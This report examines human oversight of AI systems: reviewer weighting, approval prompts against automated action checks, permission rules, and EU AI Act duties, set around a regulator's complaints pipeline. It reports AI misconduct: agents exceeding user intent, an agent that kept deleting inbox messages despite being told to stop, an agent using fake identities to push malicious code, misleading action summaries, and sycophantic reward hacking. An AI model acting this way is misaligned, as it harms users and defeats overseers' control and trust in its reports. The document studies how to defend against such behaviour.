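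Giving accurate reviewers more influence is a third option. When reviewers make independent errors and are equally reliable on good and bad rows, the best weight for each vote is:

weight = ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one 90% reviewer outvotes five 60% reviewers. But overall accuracy is a poor measure when most rows are correct, so the regulator should also measure how often each reviewer catches known errors. It shouldn't use agreement with colleagues instead, because that would penalise the only reviewer who opens the complaints.

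Giving some evaluators' feedback more weight can't fix an error that they all miss. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the model's training, so reweighting their feedback would probably have helped little.

### What can go wrong when nobody trains a model

The regulator can use its analysts' corrections to revise the pipeline's instructions instead of training the system on them. Instructions are easier to undo than training, and an analyst who writes "list every fall" states a requirement rather than just rewarding a row she likes. This is the safest default for a small team, although none of these experiments directly compares it with training on the same feedback.

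Choosing between outputs or prompts by analysts' approval also creates pressure to please, even though the model itself doesn't change. Suppose an agent gives the right and the wrong answer about falls equally often. If it drafts four answers and a judge picks the one it predicts the analyst will most approve of, the persuasive wrong answer wins whenever it appears in at least one draft, which is 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, uses the term "in-context reward hacking" for exploitation that happens while a model is in use rather than in training.

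Stored information about the analyst can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages that invited them to agree when they shouldn't. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. When they trained a small model with grading rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness, the effect was less than half as large, though the experiments aren't directly comparable. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality also increased agreement, even when it came from a different person. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

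The prompt should include the analyst's criteria but generally not her opinions. An instruction such as "Count near-falls separately" helps the pipeline do its task. A stored note that she suspects blood pressure tablets of causing most falls could bias the agent's report towards that belief, and she would probably approve the report.

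## How does analysts' feedback compare with other forms of human oversight?

Suppose the regulator now lets an AI agent act on the complaints as well as read them. The agent deletes duplicate records, emails pharmacists for missing details and updates the database behind the committee's table. The analyst can still correct its results, but the regulator has other ways to oversee it. It could use approval prompts for single actions, or have a second AI model review the actions and pass the doubtful ones to a person. It could also audit a sample of the work afterwards, or rely on principles written before the agent started.

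| Form of oversight | What the person decides, and when | Main cost | Failures it catches best | Does the system improve? | Who is expected to answer for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's feedback | What a good output is, after seeing some | Expert reading time | Wrong or missing content | Yes, if the correction reaches the pipeline | The analyst who signs off the output |
| Approval prompt | Whether one action may go ahead, just before it happens | An interruption for every action | Visibly dangerous actions, while attention lasts | Rarely | Whoever clicked "approve" |
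| Automated review | Only the cases that the check passes on | Computing, and some blocked safe actions | Familiar kinds of danger, at any speed | If its developer learns from the misses | The organisation that chose to rely on it |
| Audit | Whether past work was acceptable | Reading time, and harm already done | Patterns that no single case shows | If someone acts on the findings | Whoever ran the system |
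| Written principles | How the system should behave in cases nobody has seen yet | Drafting and testing | Conflicts that the writers foresaw | Only when someone revises them | Whoever wrote or adopted them |

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still exceed the scope of its task. The complaints pipeline had the opposite fault. It left out the falls, and it took no action that an approval prompt would have brought to the analyst's attention.

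### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code used to show approval prompts by default. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans to a mode in which an AI model reviews actions, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. If the blocks continue, the approval prompts return.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment behind the change. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous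 ever ran, because only the text on the screen had changed. The automated check judged the same commands. The full comparison follows from the published counts:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check blocked 89.0%. If either a refusal or a block had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Having a person review every prompt in addition to the check would therefore have raised the share stopped by just over half a percentage point.

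The testers also did worst on the commands the check missed, where they were most needed. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of six.

Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the check's refusal rate stayed flat. This looks like fatigue or habit, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

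With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two points. Whether the figure applies to other people and other decisions is less certain. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Some may have assumed, correctly, that the test environment was safe. The experiment also covered only one kind of decision, whether to refuse a clearly dangerous command. It doesn't show how well an analyst can tell whether a plan suits its purpose or a row leaves out a fall.

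Because the comparison includes only dangerous commands, a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier test, reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives some idea of the false alarms. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission, and so misjudged the user's intent, which the user knows better than any check does.

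Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The company did not assign users to the two modes at random, so the check may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

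### When people do better at approval

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, such as spending money or deleting something, and seven went beyond what the user had requested. Calculated from the published counts and differences, people who approved each action separately blocked roughly 60% of the seven, while an automated review blocked about 54%, a difference that could be due to chance.

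Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, which described everyday actions in plain language, and more than a third of these should have been refused. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among many ordinary ones. The studies differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that approval works better when bad actions are common and easy to recognise than when they are rare and hard to recognise, as most are on real projects.

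*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Approving a routine-looking request to run a set-up script, for example, also approves whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action. For the complaints agent, the analyst would learn far more from "Delete 212 records; a backup exists" than from the raw database command.

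People who review one kind of work carefully may not review another kind as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but heavy users may both hear of more incidents and tire more of prompts. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

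### Why plans get more scrutiny than actions

Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts about single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely.

A plan also contains more to object to than a single action does. If it consists of 16 separate decisions and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each one, she will reject the plan 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶), even though she is no more careful per decision than she is with single actions. The rejection rates also don't measure how many approved plans were wrong, and some users may reject a plan only because they want a small change.

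A request to review a plan is 13 times as likely to lead to a change as a request to approve an action, so it is a better use of an interruption. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had requested. A reviewer can spot the first two problems in a plan before any work begins, and the third in a list of the finished changes. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend letting the agent complete a logical unit of work and then showing the person all the changes together.

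For the complaints agent, the analyst could approve a plan to merge duplicates and email pharmacists about missing doses, then review the merged records as a batch. But an agent may depart from its plan or give a misleading account of what it did, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest auditing the agent's summaries against the raw log of its actions. If the summary lists 212 merged duplicates and the log shows 230 deletions, someone should check the other 18 deletions.

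### Deciding in advance

A person can avoid many interruptions by setting rules beforehand. In Yan's experiment, a third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but did not reliably reduce total time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

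The group with rules blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far, 20 percentage points less than the group asked to approve every action. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, "allow" rules let through only 15, and people approved the other 133 when the agent asked. Perhaps people trusted a prompt more when their own rule had produced it, but the three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't test that explanation.

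These participants had the same difficulty as people who write grading criteria before seeing any outputs. The rule "Never delete anything" is easy to write, but it would stop the agent from removing a duplicate. A rule telling the agent to ask first allows for such cases, but a person still has to decide each one.

AI developers also write principles for their models. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), the company replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why the model should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, the model should generally put safety first, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) bases its guidance on faithfulness to human intent and treats a person's instructions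 as usually the clearest sign of that intent. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover.

Documents like these can influence a model's behaviour in millions of conversations that no analyst will read. They can encourage it to ask about an ambiguous instruction or admit that it skipped part of a task. But their writers knew nothing about the committee or its interest in falls, so the analyst still has to supply that context. Her corrections can reach the pipeline the same day, while only the developer can revise the principles.

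An agent can also ignore a written principle, so some limits need to be enforced. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. If the complaints agent must never delete an original complaint, the regulator should write that rule down and also deny the agent permission to delete originals.

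### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording, under which the people assigned to oversight must be in a position to:

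- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a minor tool needs less than a dangerous one. The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The European Commission's *Article 26* text also requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

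As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes, Article 14 requires that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present for each decision. Baum and Laux contrast this with Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and so seems to require a person in the loop. They argue that someone who watches from outside the loop and can really intervene may protect people better than someone inside it who approves whatever the system produces.

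These duties do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act, in force since July 2026, moved the date for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a date of 2 August 2028, which is a year later than the previous date.

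The AI Act's provisions on automation bias will be difficult to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the causes of the bias do not match how the Act divides duties between a system's provider and the organisation that uses it. Proving in court that the bias occurred is also hard, because for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased person would have decided.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that the list in Article 14 covers understanding the system's output but never mentions its input. This gap matters for the complaints, because an analyst could interpret the dry-mouth row perfectly and still not learn of the falls. A pipeline that only tabulates complaints may fall outside the Act's high-risk categories, but a regulator that used Article 14 as a checklist would need to add access to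 the original text.

### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that these requirements can do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed that a person must keep discretion over the decision, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

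He argues, first, that the evidence suggests people can't reliably do what these policies require. They follow bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. Second, because the policies are written as if people can do it, they make a faulty system seem safe enough to adopt. The officials and vendors who chose the system can then blame the person overseeing it.

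One of Green's examples is a man whom Detroit police arrested because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed poor investigative work, though he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but he argues that no reviewer could have made it appropriate to use that system.

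Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, including evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. If officials distrust a system so much that they expect people to override it often, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

Most of his evidence comes from risk scores, facial recognition and other systems that predate today's language models. Newer results, including the 13.6% refusal rate and the experiments on automation bias, mostly support his first step. The second step is harder to test because an agency might have adopted a bad system even without a reviewer.

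Sterz and colleagues reply that critics and supporters of human oversight both need a clearer idea of when it is effective. Since its main purpose is to reduce risk, they propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How the regulator's analyst could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that really changes the outcome | The committee acts on the table before she can hold it back |
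| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of what would reduce it | She sees the rows but not the complaints |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | She has just answered 50 prompts |
| Fitting intentions | A genuine aim of reducing the risk | Her manager rewards her for speed |

Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. A stop button that doesn't work gives an overseer no causal power, however prominent it is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds advice from research on job design, such as making the work meaningful enough that overseers want to do it well.

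Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make someone morally responsible. This strengthens Green's objection about scapegoats. An analyst who couldn't see the complaints was not morally responsible for missing the falls, regardless of what she signed. The law may not follow that reasoning, and the EU has dropped the directive that would have adjusted civil procedure for disputes over AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027, contracts will determine whether human oversight is real, if anything does.

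The four conditions describe what good oversight would need, but they don't show that people in ordinary jobs can provide it, so they don't refute Green. Sterz and colleagues call for empirical studies of that question. They also differ from Green on written justifications. He lists requiring one for every override among the measures that deserve evaluation, while they warn that someone who must file a report after each override may stop overriding. The experiment on emissions figures gives some support to the warning, because reviewers who had to type corrections made fewer of them.

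Another reply is that Green criticises only part of human oversight. He defines the term as judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. When an algorithm ignores something important, he prefers to change the algorithm, as an analyst does when she adds falls to the pipeline's instruction. His evidence therefore supports collecting corrections that change the system, and putting less trust in a person who can only accept or override one output at a time. The regulator still needs to check that the analyst's corrections work.

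### The case for keeping analysts in the loop

An automated check can block a dangerous command without information about what the committee needs. The analyst knows those needs, but she learned some of them by reading complaints, as with the falls. If she stops reading complaints, she will stop making such discoveries and may lose the skill to judge the work.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that failures are unavoidable in systems flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs. They disagree with people who expect better training to remove the need for the analyst. Better training also can't settle whether a near-fall counts as a fall, because the regulator's own analysts disagree about it.

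People also sometimes stop harm that nothing else would have stopped. In *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, Neely (2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed from a security test with some safeguards switched off. An agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but a human reviewer caught the attempt. By Neely's account, the institute said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm, and that it might not be enough against a more capable agent. Neely concludes that approvers need independent information as well as the agent's account of what it wants to do. For the complaints, the analyst should be able to open the original text without going through the agent.

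### The case for moving them out of routine review

Routine approval uses up the attention that an analyst needs for harder judgements. If the complaints agent takes 300 actions in an hour and she spends 20 seconds on each, the prompts alone take 100 minutes. She will probably skim them or switch them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start with the prompts off. Without an automated check, actions are therefore often reviewed by a tired person or not at all. If she skims, her clicks still record her approval, which could later make her look responsible for actions she never properly considered.

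An automated check could greatly reduce the number of actions an analyst has to review. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and the check blocks 89% of the dangerous ones and 0.4% of the safe ones. If it sent every blocked action to the analyst, she would see 89 dangerous actions and about 40 safe ones. Most would deserve a refusal, so she would have good reason to read each carefully.

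But if only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, she would see about 40 false alarms for each real danger, and might soon start approving those by habit as well. In the first case, 11 dangerous actions would also go ahead without anyone seeing them. The regulator would still need backups, firm limits on what the agent can do, and an audit of a sample of the actions the check allowed.

### Matching the oversight to the task

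Where the analyst should be depends partly on whether someone can undo an error, whether competent people could disagree about the right answer, and how fast the work runs. The complaints agent's tasks differ on all three.

| Task | Can someone undo an error? | Could competent people disagree? | Speed | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging duplicate records, with a backup | Yes | Rarely | Fast | Automated check, then a sample audit |
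| Emailing 400 pharmacists | No | Rarely | Fast | One approval for the message and the list of recipients, then an automated check |
| Deciding whether near-falls count | Yes, until the table goes out | Yes | Slow | Analysts' feedback, with the committee settling disputes |
| Recommending a public warning | Hardly | Yes | Slow | A person decides, with the original complaints at hand |

The best time for human review depends mostly on whether the action can be undone. If a backup exists, a mistake that the audit finds on Friday takes an hour to fix. A misleading email to 400 pharmacists can't be recalled, so someone should read it before it is sent, but one reading is enough. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey had similar priorities. In more than half of their answers about what would make them give agents more autonomy, they wanted agents whose actions are bounded, observable or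 reversible.

The regulator shouldn't leave a decision to an automated check when competent people could disagree about it, however accurate the check is on dangerous commands. The check would apply one definition of a fall to every complaint, and nobody would notice that this settled a question the analysts disagreed on.

The tasks that are hardest to oversee combine errors that nobody can undo, disagreement about the right answer, and work too fast for a person to follow. An example would be an agent that texts patients advice about stopping their tablets as soon as each complaint arrives. Reviewers asked to approve every text would soon do so out of habit, and an audit would come too late for a patient who had already stopped. The regulator could hold the texts in a queue until a pharmacist has read them, but if that makes the service too slow to be useful, the regulator shouldn't let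 the agent send them.
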